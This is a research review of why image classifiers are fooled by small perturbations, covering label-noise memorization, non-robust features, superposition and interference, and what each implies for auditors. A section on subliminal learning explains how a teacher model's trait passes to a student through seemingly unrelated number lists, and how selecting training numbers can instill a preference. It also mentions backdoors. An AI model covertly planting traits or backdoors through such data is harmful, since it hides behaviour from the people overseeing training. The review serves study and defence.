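An attacker who can change each pixel by less than 0.9 cannot make a white pixel negative, so a classifier that checks whether the pixels are positive is extremely robust. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 was then enough to reverse its answer on almost every test image.

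The network became fragile because it had memorized the wrong labels. A white square mislabelled "black" differs only slightly, in its pixel noise, from correctly labelled white squares. To fit both labels, the network has to change its output over a very short distance, and it does so in many places besides the training images. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, before the network had memorized the wrong labels, it was robust. The fragility requires both label noise and pixel noise. Without pixel noise, all white squares would be identical, and no network could label some of them differently.

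Engstrom and colleagues accept that the example shows overfitting can make a model vulnerable. An auditor therefore can't conclude that the data contains a fragile feature just because a model is vulnerable. The example doesn't show that overfitting explains the vulnerability of photograph classifiers, which have far fewer wrong labels to memorize.

Nakkiran also calls the formal definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because every data set has features that satisfy it. For the squares, let f be +1 for white and −1 for black, and let f′ equal f when every pixel is within 0.1 of pure white or pure black, and −f otherwise. The two functions agree on every image in the data. But each image has 3,072 pixel values, and at least one is almost certainly so close to the edge of its allowed range that a change of 0.01 would push it outside. That change reverses f′, so f′ counts as a useful, non-robust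 feature even though the data have no fragile directions.

Engstrom and colleagues did not answer Nakkiran's criticism directly. In their reply to Goh, who had found a different gap in the definition, they wrote that the framework was meant to describe and predict their experiments, and that a more precise one remained for future research. This concession seems fair. Nakkiran's criticism means that satisfying the definition proves very little, but it does not undermine the relabelling results, which depend on what a new network can learn and not on which functions exist.

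### How common bugs are

Bugs also turn up in ordinary attacks, as Crawford and colleagues found with their four retrained copies of the attacked network. They define an adversarial bug as an adversarial example that works without adding or removing predictive features of the data. To identify bugs, they averaged the copies' outputs and calculated

(distance between the average outputs for the original and altered image) ÷ (typical distance for two natural images of the original and target classes)

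where the distance (Jensen–Shannon) compares two lists of class probabilities. A value of 1 means that the altered image differs from the original, for the other networks, as much as a real deer photograph differs from a real cat photograph. A value near 0 means that they hardly respond to the change.

The table gives the share of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with a value below 0.10. With a cut-off of 0.05, the share at 3/255 falls from 39.6% to 32.3%. The last column is for sharpness-aware training, which minimizes the loss under the worst small change to the parameters.

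| Largest change per number | Ordinary network's accuracy under attack | Bugs, ordinary training | Bugs, sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Bugs are common among small perturbations and rare among large ones, apparently because changing a model's answer by moving a predictive feature usually takes a larger perturbation. A search for the smallest edit that changes the answer is therefore especially likely to find a bug.

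Sharpness-aware training removed many bugs without making the predictive features harder to move. The change needed to move them had an average L2 size of 0.38 with or without this training, compared with 1.61 in an adversarially trained network. This is good evidence that bugs and non-robust features are separate weaknesses.

Bugs are also much less stable. Crawford and colleagues took successful attacks with a limit of 16/255 and applied the small crops, rotations, flips and colour shifts used to train the network. About 95% of ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label, while about 86% of examples made with Nakkiran's search went back to the correct one. An auditor who has only one model could use this as a quick first check, although the result depends on which alterations the model was trained with and how strong they were.

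Crawford and colleagues caution that the two kinds of example probably lie on a continuum. Even a search designed to find bugs may move some predictive features a little.

### Four training methods

Every network discussed so far learned by predicting labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is too narrow a test of a feature's usefulness. The researchers compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in the training images of one class. A network can classify images very accurately by the backdoor, but few people would call it a real feature of the class. They propose that a truly useful feature should help a network however it learns. They compared four training methods.

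- In supervised learning, the network predicts each image's label.
- In contrastive learning (they used SimCLR), the network receives two randomly altered versions of each image and learns to give them similar activations, and to give different images different ones.
- In masked image modelling (MAE), the network fills in parts of an image that the experimenter has hidden.
- In diffusion (DDPM), the network learns to remove random noise from an image.

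Only supervised learning uses labels. To compare all four, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each network's activations and measured its accuracy. "Feature" has a slightly different sense here, since they treat it as a filter g that keeps one kind of content in an image and removes the rest. In practice they built a robust and a non-robust data set in much the same way as Ilyas and colleagues, by matching activations in a supervised network. If U(g, T) is the accuracy after training by method T on the filtered images, and U(T) the accuracy after training on ordinary ones, then

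relative usefulness = U(g, T) / U(T)

cross-paradigm relative usefulness = the lowest relative usefulness over the four methods

For example, if a method gives 80% accuracy from ordinary photographs and 32% from filtered ones, the relative usefulness is 0.4.

| Data set | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.672 | 0.134 |

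On Tiny-ImageNet, the non-robust features had a relative usefulness of 0.645 in supervised learning but only 0.141 in diffusion, compared with 0.880 and 0.861 for robust features. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts".

The non-robust images in this comparison visibly show randomly chosen objects, with only a faint pattern related to the label. Labels direct a supervised network to that pattern. The other methods train without labels, and the visible object is far more useful for filling in a hidden patch or recognizing a cropped copy. They may therefore have scored low because they ignored the pattern, rather than because it lacked information.

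Another experiment by Li and colleagues partly answers this. They extracted non-robust features from a contrastive network and wrote them into images that began as random noise, so no visible object competed with the pattern. A new contrastive network trained on these images reached 60.0% accuracy, but a supervised network reached only 18.7%, even though it had the labels. The ratios in the table may exaggerate the effect, but the training method clearly matters.

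Perturbations show the same dependence. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred well among three supervised architectures (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-V3), but poorly between training methods, even when a supervised and a contrastive network shared an architecture. In one test, a classifier scored 78.5% on unaltered images. Attacks on the labelling loss reduced this to 0.8%, while attacks on the contrastive loss reduced it only to 70.3%. The difference between training methods is one of degree, since the gap narrowed as they removed parts of the contrastive method. Removing its random alterations and extra output layer lowered accuracy under attack to 59.8%, and using a simpler loss that only pushed the activations away from those of the original image lowered it to 33.2%.

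### Useful for one task

Even if Li and colleagues are right that a supervised network's non-robust features are useless to networks trained in any other way, an auditor of the supervised network would still need to know about them, because the auditor wants to know what this classifier's answers depend on. A diffusion model's inability to learn from a pattern is weak evidence about that. If anything, the word "shortcut" suggests that the classifier does use the pattern, because a shortcut is a cue that a model uses as an easier route to the right answer.

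The backdoor comparison supports the same objection. A planted pattern has no natural connection with its class, and a network trained on clean images will ignore it. An auditor still hopes to find it, because whoever planted it can control the model's answers. Similarly, a network may depend on the compression grid in the heron photographs even though another network cannot learn it.

The lowest score over four methods measures how general the pattern is, which makes sense for someone who wants features that capture what an object is. For an auditor, the score for the method that produced the audited model is more relevant. On Tiny-ImageNet that score was 0.645, but even it doesn't measure how much the model relies on the features.

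### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Language models offer a clearer example of a pattern that is informative to one model and nearly meaningless to others. In subliminal learning (Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a "teacher" model passes a trait to a "student" model through data that seem unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure.

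1. Instruct the teacher to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on about 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask this student to name its favourite animal.

The student often answers "cat". Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between models with independent random starts.

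They also made a version with handwritten digits, which Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. The network has ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A teacher learns to classify digits, with no training signal on the extra outputs. A student with the same starting parameters then learns to match only the teacher's extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student classifies real digits much better than chance, although it was never trained on digit images or labels.

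A network with a single shared weight w shows why. Let the digit score be z = aw and the extra output be h = bw, with a and b fixed. Training the teacher to raise z moves w in proportion to a, which changes h in proportion to ab. A student with the same a and b moves its weight to match this change, in proportion to b × ab. Its digit score then changes in proportion to a × b × ab = (ab)², which is never negative. For a student with different values a′ and b′, the change is proportional to a′b′ab, which can be negative. In a full network, a matrix multiplied by its own transpose replaces the square. The guarantee is exact only for a single small training step, though part of the effect persists over many steps.

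Studies of language models also suggest that the trait passes from teacher to student through connections specific to one model. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, reasoned that random noise in the model's weights should weaken the effect if learned associations carried the trait (for instance, if a cat-loving teacher wrote more nines because cats have nine lives). When they added the same noise to teacher and student, the effect instead became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model.

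*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) found that instructing a model to love cats acts largely like adding a steering vector. The vector makes the model talk about cats and slightly shifts its choice of numbers, in a way that depends on that model's own parameters. A student copied from the same model can predict the numbers better by learning the same vector, and it picks up the preference for cats as a result. In a different model, the cat direction affects numbers differently, so learning it would do little to help that student predict the first model's numbers.

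*Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026), a preliminary note, gives an example that involves no teacher model. Long and Paulo generated lists of uniformly random numbers and estimated how training on each number would affect a small Llama model's tendency to name the elephant as its favourite animal. They excluded the 27% of numbers estimated to reduce that tendency most and trained the model on the rest. It then named the elephant 80% of the time, up from 17% before training. The random numbers contained nothing about elephants, so the association must come from the model. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between training runs that used the same recipe with different random seeds and data orders.

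### How private the channel is

Later experiments show that a shared starting point helps a great deal but is not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the number experiment with many pairs of small models. They counted how often a student became more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal. The control students had trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

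| Teacher and student (Pythia, except the last row) | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the lowest share is well above chance, but the typical gain between different models is small. Some of that gain may come from patterns that many models could learn. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, the new lists kept 40–92% of the same-model effect in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo.

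Traits can also transfer between different models when the training data carry more meaning. Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, including animal names, and found no consistent advantage for pairs that shared a model. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely words, removing the animal names sharply reduced the effect, and almost none of it transferred from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that selects ordinary preference data (pairs of a better and a worse reply) according to how an instruction changes a teacher's preferences. Its effects also transfer to different student models. Natural text can carry cues that many models interpret similarly, which is much harder to do with a filtered list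 of numbers.

The channel is also fragile within one model. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA, which adds small adjustable matrices to a frozen model. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers with the standard system prompt from training, but in only 12.9% without it. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, so they call it an artifact of LoRA. That conclusion is too strong, since Tang and colleagues later produced the effect by training all the parameters of a Pythia model.

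Networks with different architectures learned from the relabelled photographs, so the connection between the photographs' patterns and the classes did not depend on one network's parameters. In subliminal learning, a list of numbers is strongly connected with elephants only for a model whose parameters happen to link them.

In the digit experiment, the student does well on real test images, so it did learn to recognize digits, but the extra outputs conveyed that knowledge only because the two networks started from the same parameters. Good test accuracy in a second network is therefore not enough to show that a pattern belongs to the data. The second network also has to start from different parameters, and preferably have a different architecture.

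### What transfer can and cannot establish

A pattern that predicts labels in the data is available to every model trained on those data, so if a similar model does not respond to it, that is evidence against the pattern being a feature of the data. This evidence is strong in Nakkiran's experiment, where the two networks differed only through the randomness of training. It is weaker when the second model might have been unable to learn the pattern, as with a contrastive network trained to ignore changes of colour.

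Tang and colleagues found a similar problem in language models, where the abilities to pass on and to acquire a trait develop separately. With the word-probability method, Pythia models at 2,000 steps of pretraining could already pass a preference to fully trained students, but acquired almost nothing from fully trained teachers. A transfer can therefore fail because the student is weak. Testing in both directions, or with several second models, makes misreading such a failure less likely.

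Successful transfer is limited evidence too, because shared architectural biases or a similar geometry of features can also produce it. Transfer to a model with a different architecture and training method is better evidence about the data than transfer to a second copy of the same model.

None of these results establishes whether the audited model uses the pattern. Nakkiran's squares show that a pattern can matter to only one network. About 1,000 of the 10,000 training images had wrong labels, and the network learned to reproduce nearly all of those labels, which it could do only by using the pixel noise in those particular images. The network's answer therefore depends on that noise for about a tenth of its unaltered training images, though nothing in a fresh sample would lead a second network to learn the same noise.

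The perturbations Nakkiran made for photographs may be different. Most of them stop working after a slight crop or rotation, and a network trained on cropped and rotated images probably doesn't depend much on such fragile patterns. This is an inference, because neither Nakkiran nor Crawford and colleagues measured how the network's ordinary answers change when the patterns are absent. To find out, an auditor has to remove or alter the pattern in natural inputs and observe how the audited model responds, regardless of how other models respond to it.

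## The case that they are interference between real features

An adversarial perturbation could also be a mixture of real features. On this view, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Adding a little of many features, most of them unrelated to gibbons, can therefore produce a strong signal for "gibbon". The network uses each of these features on ordinary images, but the mixture doesn't depict anything.

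### Storing more features than dimensions

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in very small networks. Each network receives a list of feature values x, compresses it into a shorter list h = Wx, and rebuilds the original as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b contains an adjustable offset, or bias, for each feature. Each column of W is one feature's direction in the compressed layer.

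One network had two dimensions for five features of different importance. When the features were usually present, the network used one dimension for each of the two most important features and left out the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

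Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If each has length 1, their overlap (dot product) is 0.31, on a scale where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. When one feature has a value of 1, its neighbours seem to have a value of 0.31 even if they are absent. This interference does little harm when each feature is rarely present, because few features are active at once and a small negative bias can remove what they add to the others. Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of directions that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, n, while only n can be exactly at right angles.

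Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading for feature j as

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where vⱼ is the feature's direction, with length 1, and aⱼ is its value. The first term is the feature's own activation, and the sum is the interference from all the others.

Suppose 400 features each overlap a target feature by 0.05. An ordinary image might contain four of them, each with a value of 1. Together they add 0.2 to the target's reading, which a bias of −0.3 removes. An attacker who raises all 400 by 0.05 adds 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1.0, as much as if the target were fully present. Raising the target alone by 0.05 adds only 0.05. Real overlaps have mixed signs, so they partly cancel out in ordinary images, but an attacker can raise the features with positive overlaps and lower the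 rest.

How much this helps the attacker depends on how we measure the attack's size. The 400 small changes have a combined L2 size of √(400 × 0.05²) = 1.0, and a change of that size to the target alone would also move it by 1.0. The best attack of L2 size 1.0 changes all 401 features and moves the target by about 1.4. Interference helps the attacker a lot if the limit applies to each feature's change separately, but only modestly in this example if it applies to the combined L2 size. Real attackers are limited in how much they can change the pixels, and the network's earlier layers determine how far a pixel change moves each feature.

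### Interventions in toy networks

In a network without superposition, the weights connecting the inputs to the first reconstructed feature are (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition they are more like (1, e, −e, e, …), where e is a small overlap. Elhage and colleagues attacked their networks with perturbations a tenth the size of an average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features stored per dimension. More data would not necessarily reduce this vulnerability, because the best solution for sparse features uses superposition even with unlimited examples.

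Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks and varied the share of features present in a typical input from 100% down to 10%. Networks trained on sparser features had more superposition and were more vulnerable, except for a dip where features formed opposite pairs. Varying sparsity also changes the inputs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should, if anything, hide the effect, because with fewer active features more outputs are stuck at zero, where a small perturbation doesn't change them.

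Gorton and Lewis also intervened in the other direction by training networks on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. In a pair they examined closely, the average overlap between different features was about twice as high in the non-robust network. Many of the robust networks were even harder to attack than their amount of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suggest that some arrangements of overlapping features are safer than others, in which case the number of features per dimension explains only part of a network's vulnerability.

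Adversarial training does not easily remove all superposition. When Elhage and colleagues tried to do this, they needed attacks 80% as large as the input, which are no longer small changes.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition because networks drop non-robust features and so have fewer features to store. Less superposition would then be a by-product of robustness rather than its cause. Using the same toy network, Elimadi gave 30 features an amplitude of 6.0 and labeled them robust, and gave the other 70 an amplitude of 0.2 and labeled them non-robust. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels tested. Ordinary networks dropped none at the two sparsest levels.

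The low amplitudes almost guarantee the exact match, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. The attack's limit was a tenth of the average input's size, or roughly 1 on these data, which is five times the largest value any of the 70 features can take. The network also reconstructs its input instead of predicting a label, so these features don't fit the definition of non-robust features as ones that predict a label until someone attacks them. Elimadi acknowledges that the setup only approximates the distinction between robust and non-robust features. The paper also reports that the dropped features interfered more than the others, but its printed formula uses WWᵀ, which compares the 20 hidden units, instead of WᵀW, which compares the 100 features.

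### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

If attacks exploit interference, we should be able to predict them from the directions a network has learned. Stevinson and colleagues tested this with a task in which each input contains evidence for k classes and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. They can recompute the correct answer after an attack, so they count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

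Their network compresses the evidence into m dimensions with a matrix Wₑ, then scores each class c by the dot product of the result with a class direction w_c. To raise the score of a target class t over that of the source class s, the best change of a given L2 size is

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s)

In the trained networks, the directions in Wₑ nearly match the class directions. Under the formula, the evidence for each class therefore changes in proportion to the overlap between that class's direction and w_t − w_s.

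Adding labels to one of their examples shows what this means. Three classes share two dimensions, with cat at (1, 0), dog at (0, 1) and truck at (1, −1)/√2. To turn a cat into a dog, the formula lowers the cat evidence by 1, raises the dog evidence by 1, and lowers the truck evidence by 1.41. The largest change is to the truck evidence, which is irrelevant to turning a cat into a dog, and it accounts for half of the attack's total effect. If the truck direction were (1, 1)/√2 instead, the attack would not change the truck evidence. The two networks have the same number of classes and dimensions, but their attacks differ because their class directions overlap differently.

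Stevinson and colleagues compared the formula with perturbations found by PGD, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. Random directions scored about 0. This agreement is limited evidence for interference, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores in a linear network. PGD follows the gradient, so it should match the formula even when the class directions don't overlap. The overlaps matter because they bring unrelated classes, such as the trucks, into the attack.

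Removing superposition is a better test. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks changed its answer without also changing the correct one. In networks with two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. A network with five dimensions and the same four classes per dimension was 33.5% accurate under attack. Some of the decline may occur because extra classes also give the attacker more wrong answers to aim for.

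The overlaps also affect transfer. Stevinson and colleagues varied how often evidence for different classes occurred together, trained networks from different random starts, and compared their patterns of overlap. The similarity figures below are for six classes in two dimensions.

| Evidence for different classes | Similarity of overlaps | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Occurs independently | 0.18 | 5% |
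| Occurs in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Occurs together for neighbours in a ring | 0.92 | 98% |

Correlations in the data restrict how a network can arrange its features without too much interference. If the correlations are strong, essentially only one arrangement is possible, apart from rotating all the feature directions together, which doesn't change how much they overlap. Networks with the same overlaps have the same best attack. A perturbation can therefore transfer because two networks store their features in similar ways, even if it corresponds to no pattern in the data.

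### Weaker evidence from image classifiers

Nobody has a list of the true features in an image classifier, so researchers estimate superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions chosen from a long learned list. They compared ResNet-18s that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet at different attack sizes. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately when allowed the same number of directions per input. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since crowded features should be harder to separate.

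The researchers could change robustness and measure the change in this estimate of superposition, but they couldn't set superposition directly in a real network. The result therefore can't show that less superposition would make an image classifier robust. The same result would appear if adversarial training made a network ignore many faint patterns, leaving simpler activations that are easier to reconstruct.

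The autoencoders also provide some evidence that attacks are mixtures of features. In the last stage of the ResNet-18, ordinary images activated 126 autoencoder features on average, compared with 351 for images attacked with PGD and 128 for images attacked with Goodfellow and colleagues' weaker one-step method. We would expect the increase under PGD if the attack adds a little of many features. However, an autoencoder trained on ordinary images might need extra features to describe any unusual activations.

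A different estimate gives conflicting results. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also begin with a sparse autoencoder, but measure how evenly a layer's total activation is spread over the autoencoder's features. If pᵢ is the share belonging to feature i, the effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition.

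In Bereska and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training did not always lower the effective number of features, as it should if robustness required less superposition. It raised the number to as much as double on two-class tasks and cut it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wide networks tended to gain features, while narrow ones tended to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features and the deeper ones gained them. Robust networks therefore don't always store fewer features, but interference could still be a cause of attacks. The effective number of features doesn't measure how their directions overlap, and a robust network might store more features in an arrangement that reduces interference.

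Stevinson and colleagues tested their account more directly by inserting a narrow layer just before the class scores of vision transformers. They used only the class directions to predict how an attack that makes a model classify a truck as a car would change the scores of other classes, such as horse and ship. They compared this prediction with an estimate of the attack's effect on each score, calculated from the gradients. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10, with each pixel value changed by at most 2/255.

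| Width of the narrow layer | Average overlap | Correlation with prediction | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The prediction works well when the inserted layer is narrow, and it can also work with no inserted layer. With more weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters, the activations collapsed from about 29 effective dimensions to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

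The last column counts against the stronger claim that interference causes the vulnerability. Widening the layer cut the average overlap to a fifth, yet the network remained almost as easy to attack. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that low capacity is not to blame, since wider layers did help the network with blurred and noisy images. That argument is fair, but the figures also suggest that interference between class directions shapes an attack without determining whether it succeeds. Interference in earlier layers could still be responsible, because the experiment changed only the end of the network. The paper claims only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

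Interference may also explain transfer between some networks better than others. Image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 alone from different random starts developed similar overlaps between classes, apparently because the same classes were hard to distinguish. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer trained on millions of other images, accuracy was close to 100% and the order of the class directions varied randomly between runs. Shared overlaps between classes would not explain transfer between networks like these, although features in earlier layers might still have similar arrangements.

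### Small parts of visible patterns

Features can also be tied together in the image itself. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, distinguish three types of feature. Robust features respond to patterns that people recognize, such as a whole dog. Entangled non-robust features respond to small parts of those patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Independent non-robust features respond to accidental patterns in the data set that are unrelated to the visible object, such as the compression grid in the heron photographs.

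Springer and colleagues tested whether networks learn entangled features by training classifiers on relabelled photographs and testing them on images rebuilt like Ilyas and colleagues' robust set. In these images, only a robust network's features match the correct label, so a classifier that had learned only independent non-robust features should do no better than guessing.

When targets are fixed, leaked robust features lower the score. In that setting, the classifiers scored 11–14% on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images (chance is 10%) and 22–24% on rebuilt images from nine ImageNet classes (chance is 11%). With random labels, they scored 21–23% on CIFAR-10, but Goh found about the same score from leaked robust features alone. The evidence for entanglement is therefore slight on CIFAR-10 and better on ImageNet. The rebuilt ImageNet images may still contain some independent non-robust features,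 since Crawford and colleagues found that non-robust features return in images made this way.

Entanglement differs from interference. The texture of a dog's nose is evidence of a dog for any network that can detect it, while an overlap between "dog" and "truck" comes from how one network stores its features. But the two can occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that a network tends to put features that often occur together side by side when it can't place them at right angles. A nose feature might therefore overlap with a dog feature because noses and dogs appear together in the data.

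### Reading the relabelling result

In the relabelling experiments, networks trained on perturbations alone learned to classify ordinary photographs. Gorton and Lewis propose that these perturbations contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", but they did not test this.

Arbitrary overlaps between features are not enough to explain the relabelling result. Suppose a perturbation towards "deer" contains a little woodland texture and a little wheel texture. Woodland overlaps with deer because the two often occur together, so a second network that learns to associate woodland with deer will do better on real photographs. Wheels overlap with deer only because the first network lacked the capacity to represent them separately. Learning to associate wheels with deer won't help the second network classify real deer, unless it develops similar overlaps, so that wheel texture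 also moves its activations in the deer direction. The explanation therefore requires either overlaps that follow correlations in the data or networks that arrange their features alike. Experiments on a toy network with known features could test which matters more.

On this reading, Nakkiran's perturbations fool only one network because his search avoided the overlaps that other networks share. Springer and colleagues found that perturbations made to produce a chosen wrong answer in an ordinary network rarely worked on other architectures, but those made with a slightly robust network worked much more often. A little adversarial training may remove the overlaps peculiar to one network, so an attacker uses features that many networks share.

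The interference view can therefore accommodate perturbations whether or not they carry real information. It conflicts with Ilyas and colleagues' account of where fragility comes from. They define a feature's fragility by how the feature relates to the data and to the limit on the attacker's perturbations. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the answer, and fragile in a network where it overlaps with them.

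Neither explanation covers every case. In the data that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, every highly accurate classifier is fragile, however it arranges its features. In the toy task, the overlaps and the fragility both disappear when there are as many dimensions as classes. In Nakkiran's experiment with black and white squares, memorizing wrong labels made the network fragile, which is a third cause. Researchers have not measured how much each mechanism contributes to fragility on ordinary photographs.

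### Real ingredients, no new concept

When interference does cause an attack, the real features in it can mislead an auditor. If the 400 features in the earlier example, which each overlap a target by 0.05, have directions at right angles to one another, then the target's direction is exactly the sum of 0.05 of each. Adding 0.05 of all 400 therefore changes the layer's activations exactly as adding the target itself would. If the rest of the network depends only on this layer, its output is the same in both cases.

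The target is a real feature that the network may rely on in ordinary images, and the 400 ingredients are real features too. But the altered image doesn't contain the target, and the network need not have a concept that unites the 400, which may never occur together in natural images. Dismissing the perturbation as noise overlooks the features it is made of, but an auditor who looks for a hidden concept behind it is trying to interpret a side effect of fitting many features into limited space.

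Some perturbations will fall between these extremes because they combine real evidence for the target with features that only happen to overlap with it. In the deer example, the woodland could show that a classifier depends on backgrounds, which an auditor should report, while the wheels show only how it stores its features. An auditor can't separate the two by checking whether the perturbation changes the answer, since both contribute to the change.

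The same difficulty arises when researchers read a network's weights instead of its activations. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe weights that arise from interference and consider them a central obstacle to moving from explaining a single answer to explaining the whole model.

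## Whether a feature must be intelligible to people

A mixture of overlapping features, a camera's compression grid and a quirk of one network can all look like noise to a person, so we can infer little about where a pattern came from just because nobody can interpret it. The philosopher Buckner (2020) argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that researchers have been too quick to sort such patterns into signal and noise. Photographers and engineers know a third kind, the artifact, which an instrument produces while processing the world and which still carries information about it.

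### Patterns made by the instrument

A lens flare is Buckner's simplest example. The streak of light in a photograph shows roughly where the light source is and how bright it is, but its shape depends on the lens, and nobody at the scene would have seen it. Another example is the migraine aura, a jagged disturbance that spreads across the field of vision. When Buckner cycled in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest reliably gave him an aura. He had them nowhere else in the country, so an aura perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, even though it wasn't a feature of the forest.

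His third example is the Gibbs phenomenon, from mathematics. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps suddenly, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves narrows the overshoot without removing it. An engineer can use the overshoot to locate the jump accurately, but it gives the wrong height for the signal, so whether it counts as a fault depends on which of the two the engineer wants to measure.

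Buckner thinks networks probably produce similar patterns in their later layers. His evidence is that early image generators left faint checkerboards in their pictures, which researchers traced to the step size of one operation. The idea is still a conjecture for classifiers.

In an audit, "artifact" usually means an apparent feature that comes from the search method or one model's quirks and that the model does not use on natural inputs. Buckner uses the word for something different, which we can call processing artifacts, and these may well affect a model's ordinary answers. A cyclist who worked out where he was from his migraines would be relying on a processing artifact, and anyone auditing his navigation would want to know that.

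Buckner also warns against calling a pattern an artifact just because people can't see it. Many animals have an extra type of colour receptor, and where we see a dull patch in a bird's plumage, they may see strong contrasts that are really there.

Buckner connects this to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future time t, or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet only the first seems a sensible prediction. Goodman could find no formal difference between the two and concluded that we favour "green" because our practices have entrenched it. W. V. Quine replied that evolution gave us a sense of similarity that tends to pick out useful properties. But Quine also expected mature sciences to outgrow that sense, and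 Buckner asks whether networks might offer a different starting point. If networks can predict how proteins fold from patterns that nobody can grasp, we have little reason to reject those patterns just because they are strange.

The compression grid in the heron photographs is much like "grue", because no statistic computed from the existing pictures can show that the grid will stop predicting herons once the camera changes. Knowing where the grid comes from can show this, which is why Buckner wants a theory of how networks produce their artifacts.

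Until such a theory exists, Buckner suggests looking for the same pattern with many different methods, which works only if the methods differ in the part that creates the artifact. He also suggests intervening. Treating the migraine would not change the forest, which shows that the aura is not part of the forest. An auditor intervenes on the model's input instead, so the migraine could pass the auditor's test even though it fails Buckner's.

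Buckner wrongly takes "non-robust" to mean incomprehensible to humans. Ilyas and colleagues' formal definition refers only to the label and the allowed changes to the input, so a fine stripe that anyone can see may be non-robust, and a robust feature may be one that people have no name for. Adversarial training also doesn't make a network handle images as people do. In one comparison from the 2019 debate over the relabelling experiments, it lowered accuracy on pictures with simulated fog from 85.7% to 55.3%.

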